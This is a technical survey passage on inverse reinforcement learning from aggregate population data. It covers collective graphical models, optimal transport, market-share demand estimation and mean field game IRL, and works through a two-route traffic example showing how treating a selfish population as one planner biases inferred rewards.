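Sheldon and Dietterich, in *Collective Graphical Models* (2011), treat the transition counts as unknowns to infer from the state counts. Their main example is bird migration, where volunteers can count the birds at each site but can't follow individual birds. Suppose four birds are at one site and six at another on two successive dates. The counts would be the same whether no birds moved or one, two, three or four flew each way.

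A collective graphical model gives each possible table of moves a probability, calculated from the transition probabilities of a single bird. There are too many tables to list when the population is large, so Sheldon and Dietterich sample them:

1. Start with any table that matches the counts.
2. Choose a change that keeps the counts the same, such as turning one move in each direction into two birds that stay put.
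3. Decide how many times to apply the change, at random, in proportion to the probability of the resulting table.
4. Repeat many times and average the tables.

An analyst who doesn't know the transition probabilities can use expectation-maximisation: start with a guess, infer the average table, update the probabilities to match it and repeat. Sheldon and Dietterich left open when an individual's behaviour can be learned in this way, and Bernstein and Sheldon later answered that question for settled populations.

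Sampling was slow in practice. Liu, Sheldon and Dietterich (2014), in *Gaussian Approximation of Collective Graphical Models*, proved that the distribution of the counts approaches a normal distribution as the population grows. A normal distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances, so in a large population with constant shares, only the covariances can carry information about the moves.

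Another group of methods uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. Singh, Haasler and colleagues (2020), in *Inference with Aggregate Data*, start with a prior model of how one individual moves, a model of how likely a sensor is to register someone at each location, and the sensors' counts. They look for the distribution over trajectories that matches the counts with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior model. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

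With two dates and exact counts, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. It starts with the table of moves that the prior model predicts, scales each row so that its total matches the first date's count, then scales each column to match the second date's. Scaling the columns changes the row totals, so the two steps repeat until both sets of totals match. For longer periods, Singh and colleagues combine this with belief propagation, which passes the adjustments forwards and backwards in time. They prove that the combined algorithm converges if the diagram of dependencies has no loops. *Incremental inference of collective graphical models* (Singh, Haasler and colleagues, 2020) adapts it to counts that arrive continuously by keeping the most recent ones and a summary of the rest.

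Suppose towns A and B each have 50 people on Monday, and on Tuesday A has 40 and B has 60. The table shows what the procedure infers from two different priors.

| Prior probability of moving | Stayed in A | A to B | B to A | Stayed in B | Total moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.1 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 48.1 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 48.1 | 38.1 | 11.9 | 86.2 |

Both rows match the counts exactly. Multiplying rows and columns by constants never changes the ratio of the product of the two "stayed" entries to the product of the two "moved" entries. The logarithm of this ratio is the penalty for a round trip. So when an analyst infers a reward from the reconstructed moves, the penalty for moving comes entirely from the prior.

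Repeating the procedure with updated probabilities doesn't necessarily help. If the shares are exactly one half on every date, the prior table already matches the counts, so the algorithm converges at the first guess at p and the observer learns nothing about p.

### What the experiments test

Singh and colleagues simulated 100 and then 10,000 agents crossing a 20 × 20 grid over 15 time steps, with only 16 sensors to detect them. The sensors registered nearby agents more often than distant ones but did not record the agents' locations. The algorithm reconstructed the two moving clusters well. Much of this accuracy came from the prior model, which included the agents' destination, the wind and the agents' preference for staying put.

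In *Learning Hidden Markov Models from Aggregate Observations*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) estimated the transition probabilities by expectation-maximisation. In simulations with a fixed total of 5,000 people, the estimated model fitted new data worse when they pooled people into larger groups.

They then tested the method on 49,538 trajectories from geotagged tweets in Tokyo on six days in 2013. They divided the city into 224 blocks, pooled people in groups of 20, added simulated location errors and estimated the flows between blocks at four times of day. The results resembled those from the same method applied to individual trajectories, which served as the ground truth.

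The comparison is encouraging, but groups of 20 are only mildly aggregated. With 20 people spread over 224 blocks, many blocks are empty and many others contain only one person, so it is often easy to guess who went where. The researchers also kept each group's members the same from one count to the next, which required having the trajectories. A sensor network that counted all 49,538 people together would provide far less information.

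### Snapshots and potentials

Some methods infer a reward directly from a population's changing density, including *FP-IRL* (Huang and colleagues, 2023). It uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the density of many particles changes as they drift and are jostled at random. The method assumes that the drift runs downhill on a surface called a potential. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this potential corresponds to the value function of a Markov decision process. They estimate the potential from the agents' density over states and actions, then use it to calculate the transition probabilities, the policy and the reward. One application is the movement of cancer cells, where the transition probabilities are not known in advance.

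Assuming that the drift comes from a potential has much the same effect as assuming a state-only reward in the two towns, because it rules out some behaviour that the density can't. For example, if a third of a population is in each of three places, everyone might be circling clockwise, circling anticlockwise or staying put. A potential rules out the first two, because a drift that always runs downhill can't go round in a circle.

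Biologists face this problem when they measure which genes are active in single cells, because the measurement destroys the cell. They can sample other cells later but can't see what the first ones would have become. *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (Weinreb et al., 2018) shows that many different dynamics can produce the same snapshot, because cells may divide and die at unknown rates, oscillate, or differ in ways the measurement doesn't capture. Weinreb and colleagues could recover a unique answer by assuming a potential and supplying the rates at which cells enter and leave each state, both of which had to come from outside the snapshot.

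Bernstein and Sheldon's covariances would be little help here, because they arise from the same individuals appearing in successive counts. When each count is a fresh sample of a few thousand cells from a vast population, its chance fluctuations are almost independent of those in the previous count.

### Market shares and household records

Economists have estimated preferences from aggregate data for decades, with considerable success. In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes used the sales, prices and characteristics of cars sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990. A market share based on sales is a count of choices, so it belongs with the state-action counts in the first table. A share of cars on the road would be a state count, because it doesn't show who bought a car this year.

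In the simplest version of the model, all buyers value a car alike apart from random differences. A car's average value to buyers is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of people who buy it and the share who buy nothing, just as the log-odds of two actions give the difference in their values. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes let buyers' tastes vary and recovered the average values numerically.

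Working out how much of this value is due to price is difficult because a car may sell well at a high price for qualities that buyers can see and the analyst can't. The analyst therefore needs an instrument, something that affects the price but is unrelated to those hidden qualities, such as the cost of materials. Even accurate shares from a single market aren't enough, because the analyst needs to see choices under different conditions, like the observer who watched a driver before and after roadworks.

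Berry and Haile worked out how much variation in the data is enough to identify demand without assuming a particular formula for it. *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data* (2014) gives conditions that include instruments for all prices and quantities. *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* (2024) considers records that link each consumer's choice to characteristics such as income. All consumers in one market face the same prices and hidden qualities, so comparing their choices shows how demand varies with those characteristics while prices and qualities stay fixed. The analyst then needs fewer instruments, but still needs some for prices.

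Micro data of this kind are state-action counts with a fuller description of the state, so they don't have to follow anyone over time. A survey that records each household's income and purchases would be enough, even if it contacted each household only once.

### Plans that take years

Steinhardt and Evans argue in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that inferring some goals calls for following the same person over time. People often spend years doing things they dislike in order to achieve something later. An observer could more easily recognise such a plan by watching one person carry it out. But she is likely to have short records of many people instead, because websites log their visitors' actions and rarely follow anyone through the rest of their life.

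A woman might attend evening classes for four years to qualify as an accountant. Counts of how many people attend each evening would also fit a population that simply enjoys accountancy lectures, but her own record would show that she attended every week until she passed the final exam and then never returned. Counts broken down by the number of exams passed would also show this pattern, because attendance would collapse among people who had passed them all. However, an observer would need to know what people were working towards to define those categories, but could discover the goal from a trajectory by seeing when the effort stops.

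## What happens when a whole population is treated as one agent?

The people in the two towns ignored one another, but drivers in traffic can't. When each person's reward depends on the crowd, an observer can't study one person in isolation. The observer can instead treat the whole crowd as a single decision-maker, which leaves nobody outside it to interact with. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) took this approach, and Ramponi and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to learn from behaviour in a mean field game.

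Yang and colleagues applied it to Twitter. Each hour a user posts about one of the day's trending topics, and the next hour she may switch to another. Her choice depends on the crowd because she sees which topics are trending, and her posts affect what trends next.

### The distribution becomes the state

Let μ(i) be the share of users on topic i, and let π(j | i) be the probability that one of them moves to topic j in the next hour. A user who decides to switch always succeeds, so the table of these probabilities is both the common policy and the matrix of transition probabilities. A user on topic i who moves to j when the population is distributed as μ receives a reward r(i, j, μ). Yang and colleagues combine these pieces into an MDP for the whole population:

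- The state is the distribution μ.
- The action is the entire transition matrix π.
- The reward is the societal reward r̄(μ, π), the average over all users.
- The next state is the distribution that the matrix produces, μ′(j) = Σᵢ μ(i) π(j | i).

Chance plays no part in the last step, because the model has infinitely many users and their individual luck averages out.

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that solving this MDP also solves the mean field game. If that were right, an observer could apply any single-agent IRL method to a record of the distributions and matrices.

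### Fitting a neural reward

The method they chose is guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues published in 2016. It extends maximum entropy IRL to rewards computed by a neural network. The probability of a day is again the exponential of its total reward divided by Z, the sum of the same exponential over all the possibilities. Here the possibilities are sequences of matrices, which are far too many to list, so the algorithm estimates Z from simulated days:

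1. Simulate some days with a policy that picks a matrix for each distribution.
2. Adjust the network to raise the reward of the real days relative to the simulated ones.
3. Improve the policy under the new reward.
4. Repeat.

The policy produces some simulated days more often than others, so a correct estimate of Z would give each day a weight that depends on how likely the policy was to produce it. Yang and colleagues set all the weights to one to keep the calculation stable. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which days the policy happened to produce.

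The policy also has a very restricted form. The tendency to move from topic i to topic j depends only on the difference in popularity, μ(j) − μ(i), multiplied by a single learned number. That number was positive, 8.64, which means users tend to move to more popular topics. The data determined the direction of this effect, but the policy cannot represent any other reason for switching.

The network takes in a distribution and a matrix and outputs one number, so it estimates the societal reward without splitting it into individual ones. Chen and colleagues object that one can infer little from this estimate about what individuals want. In the two-route example, suppose every traveller's cost were the average, 1 − x + 2x², whichever road she took. Each traveller would then be indifferent between the roads at every value of x, but the societal reward would be the same function of x as before,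 so someone who knew it perfectly couldn't tell this population from the original one.

### 406 users in Atlanta

Yang and colleagues gathered the followers of prominent Atlanta accounts, such as the Atlanta Falcons football team's. They kept the 406 users who gave Atlanta as their location and had responded to at least two trending topics within four days. At 9am on each of 27 days, they listed the city's top 14 trending topics and added a fifteenth category for users posting about none of them. They then recorded what the 406 users did in each of the day's 16 hourly steps, up to midnight.

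The topics changed every day, so the researchers numbered them by their popularity in the morning. "Topic 1" might be a football match on Monday and an election on Tuesday. The learned reward can therefore depend on how popular a topic is but not on what it is about.

As with the two towns, shares alone would not have been enough to fit the model, because 15 topics give only 14 independent shares in each hour but 210 independent transition probabilities. According to the appendix, the researchers built the matrices by searching the users' posts every hour for words specific to each topic and recording how many users had moved from each topic to each other one. Counting a move requires knowing what the same account posted about earlier, so this population-level method used summed individual records.

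Combining the users into one agent left far fewer examples to learn from. The 21 training days contain about 136,000 hourly observations of individual users (406 × 16 × 21), but the population-level method treats them as 21 trajectories of one agent. Each hourly matrix also has 225 cells, so there are fewer than two users per cell on average.

Yang and colleagues held back the last six days and forecast each day from its opening distribution. They compared their model with a vector autoregression, which predicts each topic's share as a weighted sum of all the topics' earlier shares, and a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one hour to the next. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between forecast and actual shares, which is zero for a perfect forecast and can't exceed 1.

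| Model | Error in the final hour | Average error over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean field game | 0.0029 | 0.0049 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.0070 | 0.0081 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On data it hadn't seen, the mean field model's error was 58% smaller than the autoregression's in the final hour and 40% smaller over the day. But both baselines were weak. The recurrent network hardly worked, which Yang and colleagues put down partly to the small data set. The autoregression used 18 past hours of 15 topics, so it had to estimate 270 coefficients for each topic from only 336 hourly observations. I would have liked to see a comparison with a forecast that repeated the average share for each hour of the day.

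Yang and colleagues fitted their model's reward to the real days, using the distribution and matrix for every hour. To improve the policy that maximises this reward, they used only the first distribution of each training day. They stress that their model learned from these first distributions whereas its competitors used every hour, but this is true only of the policy step.

Accurate forecasts of the shares are also only limited evidence that the policy captures the moves behind them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their policy's matrices differed noticeably from the real ones. The reward network gave its highest scores to hours when users were concentrated on the morning's popular topics and were moving towards popular topics. The researchers say that connecting this reward with anything the population is really optimising would take more empirical work.

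### The planner in the equations

Chen and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2022. The agent in the constructed MDP chooses a matrix for everybody and accounts for how that matrix will change the distribution. It therefore solves the planner's problem and reaches a social optimum rather than an equilibrium.

The proof by Yang and colleagues goes wrong in its last line. Let Vₙ(i) be the value of being on topic i in hour n, when the population follows its equilibrium path. An individual who takes the crowd as given chooses her own probabilities q(j) of moving to each topic, so

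Vₙ(i) = max over q of Σⱼ q(j) [r(i, j, μₙ) + Vₙ₊₁(j)].

Now average this over the population, and call the result W(μₙ) = Σᵢ μₙ(i)Vₙ(i). People on different topics choose separately, so the average of their maxima is the maximum of the average:

W(μₙ) = max over π of { r̄(μₙ, π) + Σⱼ μₙ₊₁(j)Vₙ₊₁(j) }.

The argument is sound up to this point. Yang and colleagues then replace the final sum with W(μₙ₊₁), which turns the equation into the Bellman equation for the population's MDP. The two are equal on the equilibrium path, but the maximum is taken over many matrices, each of which leads to a different μₙ₊₁. In the sum, the matrix changes how many people end up on each topic, but the values Vₙ₊₁(j) stay fixed at their equilibrium levels. In W(μₙ₊₁), the values change too, because a topic may be worth more or less when a different number of people are on it.

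In the two-route example, everyone is in the start state, and next period's values are −1 on route A and −2x on route B. At the equilibrium, x is 1/2 and both values are −1. If we hold the values fixed there, the average is −1 for every split, so the maximum is −1 and the equilibrium split attains it. If we let B's value change with the split, the average is −(1 − x) − 2x², which has a maximum of −0.875 at x = 1/4. The last line of the proof treats these two maxima as equal.

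This can happen only if there are at least two periods. In the final period, nobody can change the distribution that rewards depend on. Yang and colleagues assume that people on one topic don't immediately affect the rewards of people on another, but this assumption still allows an effect an hour later.

The proof needed an observation that they make in their own appendix, where they explain why a mean field game isn't a collection of separate single-agent problems. They point out that a user's choice determines her next topic but not the population's next distribution. A planner's choice determines both.

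The set-up includes a second, smaller form of cooperation. Yang and colleagues test for equilibrium by letting everyone on a topic switch together to a new set of probabilities. If the reward for a move depends on how many others on the same topic are making it, the group accounts for crowding that each member would ignore if she chose alone.

### How large the error is

Suppose the observer knows that route A costs 1 and route B costs θx, where x is the share of travellers on B, and wants to find θ. Its true value is 2, the travellers are selfish, and she sees half of them on each route. If she correctly treats the travellers as selfish, she sets the two costs equal, θ/2 = 1, and finds θ = 2.

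If she treats the population as a single agent, she assumes that it minimises the average cost, 1 − x + θx². The slope of this cost is −1 + 2θx, which is zero at x = 1/2 only if θ = 1, half the true value.

Chen and colleagues write the population-level problem as a search for the reward that maximises

(return from the observed behaviour) − (highest return the population could get).

This score is never above zero, and it is zero when the observed behaviour is a social optimum. With the true value, θ = 2, the observed behaviour returns −1 and the best possible return is −0.875, so the score is −0.125. With θ = 1, the observed behaviour returns −0.75, which is the best possible, so the score is 0. The method therefore selects θ = 1 over the true value, and a larger sample would only increase confidence in the wrong value.

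The error grows as the crowding effect gets steeper. If B costs θxᵖ, a selfish population stops at θxᵖ = 1, while a planner would stop at (p + 1)θxᵖ = 1. The observer who assumes a planner therefore infers θ/(p + 1) instead of θ. When delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, she infers a fifth of the true value. Adding a fixed amount to B's cost for the travel time on an empty road doesn't change this fraction.

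Attraction causes the same problem as congestion. Suppose a Twitter user's reward for topic i is κμ(i), where μ(i) is the topic's share of users, and her other reasons for choosing a topic give her a softmax policy with τ = 1. At equilibrium, log[μ(i)/μ(j)] = κ[μ(i) − μ(j)]. A planner with the same entropy bonus would also count the reward that each user's presence gives to others, so the equation would have 2κ in place of κ. An observer who assumed a planner would therefore estimate κ at half its true value.

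Even an error this large often doesn't lead to bad forecasts. The table gives the share of travellers on route B after various changes. The second column shows the actual share, the third shows the forecast of an observer who infers θ = 1 and continues to assume a planner, and the last shows the forecast of someone who uses her estimate but assumes that travellers are selfish.

| Change | Selfish travellers, θ = 2 | Planner, θ = 1 | Selfish travellers, θ = 1 |
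|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Route A costs 1.2 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Roadworks add a measured delay of 0.5x to route B | 40% | 33% | 67% |

When A's cost rises to 1.2, selfish travellers use B until 2x = 1.2. The imaginary planner minimises 1.2(1 − x) + x², which also gives 2x = 1.2. The observer's two mistakes cancel here, as they would at any other cost for route A. They don't cancel in the last row, where she adds a delay she measured to one she inferred wrongly.

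The last column is the most dangerous in practice. A learned reward is attractive because engineers can use it in new simulations, but an engineer who simulated selfish drivers with θ = 1 would predict that route A is empty.

The observer can forecast correctly and still give bad advice. The toll of 1/2 on B would cut the selfish travellers' average travel cost from 1 to 0.875, but she would advise against it because she calculates that the toll would raise the average cost from 0.75 to 0.8125.

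### Why selfish behaviour can look planned

The forecasts in the third column succeed because selfish travellers, each picking the cheapest route for themselves, collectively minimise a single quantity. Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, recounts how Martin Beckmann and his colleagues discovered this between 1952 and 1954 by writing down an optimisation problem whose solution is the resulting pattern of traffic. Boyce believes this was the first time economists had used the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, then a recent result about constrained maxima, to formulate a new problem.

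Beckmann's objective adds up, over all roads, the integral

∫₀ˣ c(u) du,

where x is the traffic on the road and c(u) is the cost of using it when the traffic is u. One can picture the travellers joining a road one at a time. Each pays the cost at the moment she joins, and nobody charges her for the delays that later arrivals cause. For the two routes, the total is (1 − x) + x², which is lowest at x = 1/2.

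If a few people move from A to B, the total changes by 2x − 1 for each of them, which is also the change in the mover's own cost. At the minimum, no such move lowers the total, so nobody can gain by switching and the minimum is an equilibrium. The average cost changes by 4x − 1 instead, because it includes the added delay to everyone already on B.

Beckmann's objective for θ = 2 and the average cost for θ = 1 are both 1 − x + x². The observer who assumed a planner had therefore found a quantity that the travellers' behaviour minimises, but she mistook it for their average cost. At x = 1/2 this quantity is 0.75, while every traveller's cost is 1.

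The same thing happens on any road network where the cost of each road depends only on its own traffic. Suppose the observer has seen enough variation to work out a whole cost curve ĉ(x) for a road, on the assumption that a planner is in charge. The planner weighs the increase in total cost, the derivative of xĉ(x), where a selfish traveller weighs c(x). The two readings agree at every level of traffic if

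ĉ(x) = (1/x) ∫₀ˣ c(u) du.

The inferred cost at each level of traffic is the true cost averaged over all lower levels, so a true cost of 2x gives an inferred cost of x. With these curves, the planner's total cost is identical to Beckmann's objective, so the planner interpretation would still fit an observer's data perfectly if the authorities closed roads, changed fixed charges or let in more traffic.

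Economists call a game with such an objective a potential game. (This potential depends on the distribution of the whole population, whereas the potential in potential shaping depends on one agent's state.) A mean field game where rewards depend only on one's state and the mean field is a potential game if there is a function Φ(μ) such that, when a small group moves from one state to another, Φ changes by the group's own gain. For smooth rewards, this requires that an extra person in state s affect people in s′ as much as an extra person in s′ affects people in s, apart from effects that everyone shares equally. Separate roads meet this condition because traffic on one does not affect the other.

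A population playing rock-paper-scissors doesn't act like a single planner maximising the societal reward. If each player meets a random member of the population, more paper is bad for rock, while more rock is good for paper. In equilibrium, a third of the population plays each. A planner has no reason to prefer that split to everyone playing rock, since every win is someone else's loss and the societal reward is zero whatever people play.

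A population may behave as though it were maximising some objective even when its game has no potential. Li, Zhang and Zhao (2017), in *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization*, study finite populations in which agents affect one another only through their average state. They show that, under mild conditions, the approximate equilibrium solves a modified welfare problem, even when the finite game has no potential. This gives them a way to compute equilibria and to design games whose equilibria serve a chosen social goal. But the modified welfare is generally not the sum of the agents' utilities, so an observer trying to infer a reward can't conclude from a population's apparently purposeful behaviour that anyone is pursuing the common good.

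The costs in their model can include a term that depends on the population's average but that no single agent can influence. Smog is an example, if everyone breathes it whichever road they take. Selfish travellers ignore such a term when they choose, but a planner doesn't, so the mistaken observer can add one to make her assumption of a planner fit the data. Suppose she has timed the journeys and knows that θ is 2. She can still believe in a planner if she assumes that traffic on B gives each person a benefit of x. The average cost becomes 1 − 2x + 2x², which is lowest at x = 1/2. A neural network that is free to fit any societal reward could make an adjustment like this without anyone noticing.

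### When an equilibrium is also an optimum

Chen and colleagues say that reducing a population to one agent is valid only if the population is fully cooperative. But they also remark that if an equilibrium is unique, it is a social optimum. Taken literally, this would allow an analyst to use the population-level method on selfish people after checking that their game has a single equilibrium.

The two-route example has a single equilibrium, at x = 1/2, yet the method got θ wrong by a factor of two. The remark is mistaken because it treats a social optimum as the best of the equilibria, which would make a lone equilibrium optimal. The planner chooses among all policies together with the mean fields they produce, and only some of these pairs are equilibria. At x = 1/4, for example, the mean field is consistent with the policy, but any traveller would gain by always taking B. Ramponi and colleagues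 correctly state the general position: an equilibrium may return less than the population could get, and individuals may be able to gain by abandoning a social optimum. They conclude that the reduction implicitly assumes a socially optimal expert.

The reduction can fit selfish populations as well as cooperative ones. Selfish people sometimes reach the optimum, and then the true reward passes the population-level test. Ramponi and colleagues give an example with a good state and a bad state that nobody can leave. The more people there are in the bad state, the more likely it is that someone who tries to stay in the good state will fall into the bad one. Everyone starts in the good state and wants to stay there. If they all try to stay, they all succeed, which is the best outcome a planner could achieve.

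Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, worked out when this happens in a class of continuous-time games where people control their own drift but also move randomly. When the crowd's effect is a separate term in each person's cost, an efficient equilibrium exists from every starting distribution if and only if moving one person between any two places leaves the average cost to everybody else unchanged. On our two routes, moving someone from A to B raises the others' average cost by 2x, so the condition fails.

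Some games do meet it, even though people's costs depend on the crowd. Cardaliaguet and Rainer's method for constructing such a game, adapted to the two routes, gives costs of 1 − 2x² on A and 4x − 2x² on B. These are the original costs plus a toll of 2x on B, equal to the delay each user causes, minus each traveller's equal share of the revenue, which is 2x². Selfish travellers now settle where 4x = 1, which is the social optimum. An observer who included the toll and the rebate in her model could treat this population as one agent and get the right answer.

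Cardaliaguet and Rainer add that costs of this form are rare in practice. Even if the crowd term is derived from a potential, the game is efficient from every starting point only when the term is zero everywhere. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018), however, identifies a large group of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which the equilibrium costs no more than the planner's solution.

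A nearly efficient equilibrium doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. Cardaliaguet and Rainer show, under some convexity conditions, that the extra cost of an equilibrium is small when people have little effect on one another. Suppose route B has a cost of 0.95 + 0.1x, so that crowding hardly matters. Selfish travellers again split evenly, at a cost of 1 each, and a planner could reduce the average only to about 0.994. An observer who assumes a planner chose the split would still infer a coefficient on x of 0.05, half its true value.

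## How is an individual's reward inferred from behaviour inside a crowd?

An observer who believes that travellers are selfish can measure how busy the roads are, treat that traffic as given, and try to infer what one traveller wants, because no single traveller affects the traffic. Chen and colleagues based their Mean Field IRL algorithm on this idea, in the same work in which they criticised population-level IRL.

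### Holding the crowd fixed

Population-level IRL compares the observed behaviour with the best that the population could do together. Mean Field IRL compares it with the best that one person could do while everyone else carried on as before. It looks for the reward that maximises

J(μ_E, π_E) − max over π of J(μ_E, π),

where μ_E and π_E are the observed mean field and policy. The mean field is the same in both terms. The score is zero if everyone is already making a best response and negative otherwise.

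In the two-route example, the observer knows that route A costs 1 and route B costs θx. She records 1,000 trips and finds 500 on B, so she fixes x at 1/2. If θ were 1, always taking B would cost 0.5 and the observed policy would cost 0.75, so the score would be −0.25. If θ were 3, B would cost 1.5, and always taking A would cost 0.25 less than the observed policy, so the score would again be −0.25. Only the true value, θ = 2, scores zero. The population-level method gave θ = 1 because it allowed x to change during the search for a better policy.

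For games with many steps, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the mean field at each step from the share of sampled people in each state.
2. Start with a guess at the reward. Chen and colleagues use a neural network that takes in a state, an action and a mean field.
3. Find a best response by backward induction. At the last step, the value of an action is its immediate reward. At each earlier step, it is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.
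4. Compare the best response's return with the average return of the sampled trajectories, and adjust the network to reduce the gap.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The observer needs to know the transition probabilities or have a simulator, but she doesn't have to compute an equilibrium, which would mean solving for the policy and the crowd together for every reward she tried.

### Which rewards pass

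Chen and colleagues prove that, given unlimited independent trajectories, the true reward is one of the solutions to "score = 0". The equation has other solutions, including a reward of zero everywhere, which is also a solution in the single-agent case. The result is therefore weaker than the consistency they claim, because a consistent estimator must converge to the true value.

There are less trivial solutions too. If the observer doesn't know the cost of route A, any reward that makes the two roads equally good at x = 1/2 fits the behaviour, so A could cost 10 and B 20x. The travellers could even enjoy delays. If A gave them a reward of 1 and B a reward of 2x, nobody would gain by switching at x = 1/2. The observer recovered θ = 2 only because she knew the cost of A, the reference action. Potential shaping adds still more solutions.

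Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards may explain the demonstrations. But they also want to use the inferred reward in new environments, where those rewards can lead to different behaviour.

### The smoothed comparison

A small change in the reward can switch the best response from one action to another, which is a problem for an algorithm that improves the reward in small steps. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the best response with a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). This policy approaches the best response as β grows, but they set β to 1 in their experiments.

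The replacement does worse than a true best response, so the score can now rise above zero, and the reward with the highest score needn't be the right one. Suppose route A costs 1.5. Selfish travellers join B until 2x = 1.5, so three-quarters of them take it. If B is better than A by d, the smoothed score is

d × [3/4 − eᵈ/(1 + eᵈ)].

Both roads cost 1.5, so the true d is zero. But the score is highest when d is about 0.52, so the observer infers θ = 1.30 instead of 2. Raising β to 10 would raise her estimate to 1.93. The smoothing causes no error when travellers split evenly, because the smoothed policy also splits evenly between equally good roads.

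The smoothing gets rid of the zero reward in this case, since a d of 0.52 scores higher than a d of 0. But the theorem applies to the exact comparison, not the smoothed one.

### Five games and a battle

Chen and colleagues tested Mean Field IRL on five simulated games, each with 100 agents and 50 steps:

- **Investment:** firms pay to improve their products, and every firm loses when average quality rises.
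- **Malware:** computer owners decide when to pay to clean their machines, and being infected costs more when others are infected.
- **Virus:** people choose between going out and keeping their distance.
- **Rock-paper-scissors:** wins with different moves are worth different amounts.
- **Left-right:** people want to be on the emptier side.

The agents followed an equilibrium in the investment, malware and rock-paper-scissors games, and a social optimum in the other two. After ten plays of each game, the researchers changed the transition probabilities, for example by making infections worsen faster. They then computed the social optimum under each learned reward and measured its distance from the one under the true reward. The table gives this distance as a total Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero means the two optima are identical.

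| Game | Policy error, individual-level | Policy error, population-level | Mean field error, individual-level | Mean field error, population-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.46 | 1.51 |
| Malware | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.44 | 1.73 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 7.09 | 7.55 | 2.93 | 3.11 |
| Virus | 1.54 | 1.89 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Left-right | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Mean Field IRL reduced the errors by about 70% in the investment and malware games. In rock-paper-scissors, its advantage in policy error was smaller than the variation between runs, although Chen and colleagues say that it did much better in the competitive games generally. With the original transition probabilities, Mean Field IRL came close to the true optimum in all three competitive games, while population-level IRL was further from it.

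They also report returns. In the malware game, for example, the optimum under the true reward returned −18.1, compared with −18.5 for Mean Field IRL and −19.2 for population-level IRL. The reported returns are hard to interpret because some don't match the rewards in the appendix. In the left-right game, the average cost can't fall below 0.5 per step, so 50 discounted steps should cost at least 20 or so, but the reported cost is 0.52.

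The researchers also simulated battles between two teams of 64 on a grid. A fighter earned 5 for a kill and 0.2 for hitting an opponent, and lost 1 when hit or killed. The crowd mattered because attacking was worth less the further away a fighter's teammates were. When each fighter pursued its own reward, Mean Field IRL came closer to the trained fighters' performance. It also needed fewer battles, both in this version and when each fighter received its team's average reward. The fighters had learned by a method that doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, so the battles are a less exact test than the five games.

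### What the scores measure

Chen and colleagues compared social optima even when the demonstrations came from an equilibrium, because a game can have several equilibria but only one highest return. This choice favours the individual reward. On the two routes, an observer who infers θ = 2 correctly places the social optimum at x = 1/4. An observer who assumes a planner and infers θ = 1 places it at x = 1/2 and scores badly, even though selfish travellers do behave that way. The score therefore measures how useful a reward would be to a planner rather than how well it predicts what people will do.

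In the investment game, each extra point of quality raises a firm's reward by 0.03 per step, and each extra point of average quality lowers every firm's reward by 0.2. A planner would therefore ban investment. But a single firm can't change the average, so the penalty has no effect on its decisions. In Mean Field IRL's score, the penalty appears in both returns and cancels out. The demonstrations contain no information about the penalty, yet the social optimum depends on it, so it is hard to see how the method did so well on this game.

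Chen and colleagues also claim that their method works whether or not people cooperate. This follows from their mistaken remark that a social optimum is a kind of equilibrium. If a planner had put a quarter of the travellers on B, an observer using Mean Field IRL would set θ/4 = 1 and infer θ = 4, twice the true value. The left-right game couldn't have revealed this error, because an even split is both its equilibrium and its optimum. The virus game might have revealed it, since people who go out can infect others.

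### A hundred trajectories or one

Mean Field IRL needed fewer plays than population-level IRL, even in the cooperative games. Chen and colleagues explain that one play with N agents gives their method N trajectories, but gives the population-level method only one sequence of mean fields and policies. Ten plays with 100 agents therefore give Mean Field IRL 1,000 examples and the population-level method 10.

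Both methods used the same records, but the individual-level method got more examples from them. It fits a reward for one person's state and action, so every person at every step is an example. The population-level method fits a reward for whole distributions and policies, and ten plays provide only ten sequences of these.

Nor does Mean Field IRL need to know which actions belonged to the same person. The average return of the sampled trajectories is

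Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ qₜ(s, a) r(s, a, μₜ),

where qₜ(s, a) is the share of people who were in state s and took action a at step t. So although Chen and colleagues designed the algorithm for personal trajectories, it would work equally well with state-action counts for each step.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

Mean Field IRL assumes that people never choose a worse action, but a diner in a hurry may order something acceptable instead of looking for her favourite dish. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows for such choices by adding an entropy bonus to each agent's return. A mean field equilibrium under this return is called an entropy-regularised equilibrium.

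The bonus also makes the reward more useful for prediction. When three-quarters of selfish travellers take B, both roads cost 1.5, so an individual has no reason to prefer either road and knowing her reward isn't enough to predict her choice. Cui and Koeppl proved that with the bonus, each mean field has only one best response, and that the equilibrium is also unique if the bonus is large enough.

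Let the bonus have weight 1 and let A again cost 1.5. The share on B then satisfies

log[x/(1 − x)] = 1.5 − 2x,

so x is about 58%. The table shows what an observer would infer for θ, whose true value is 2, from each kind of population.

| The observer's method | Travellers always choose the best road (75% on B) | Travellers have an entropy bonus (58% on B) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 2.00 | 2.57 |
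| Mean Field IRL with β = 1 | 1.30 | 2.29 |
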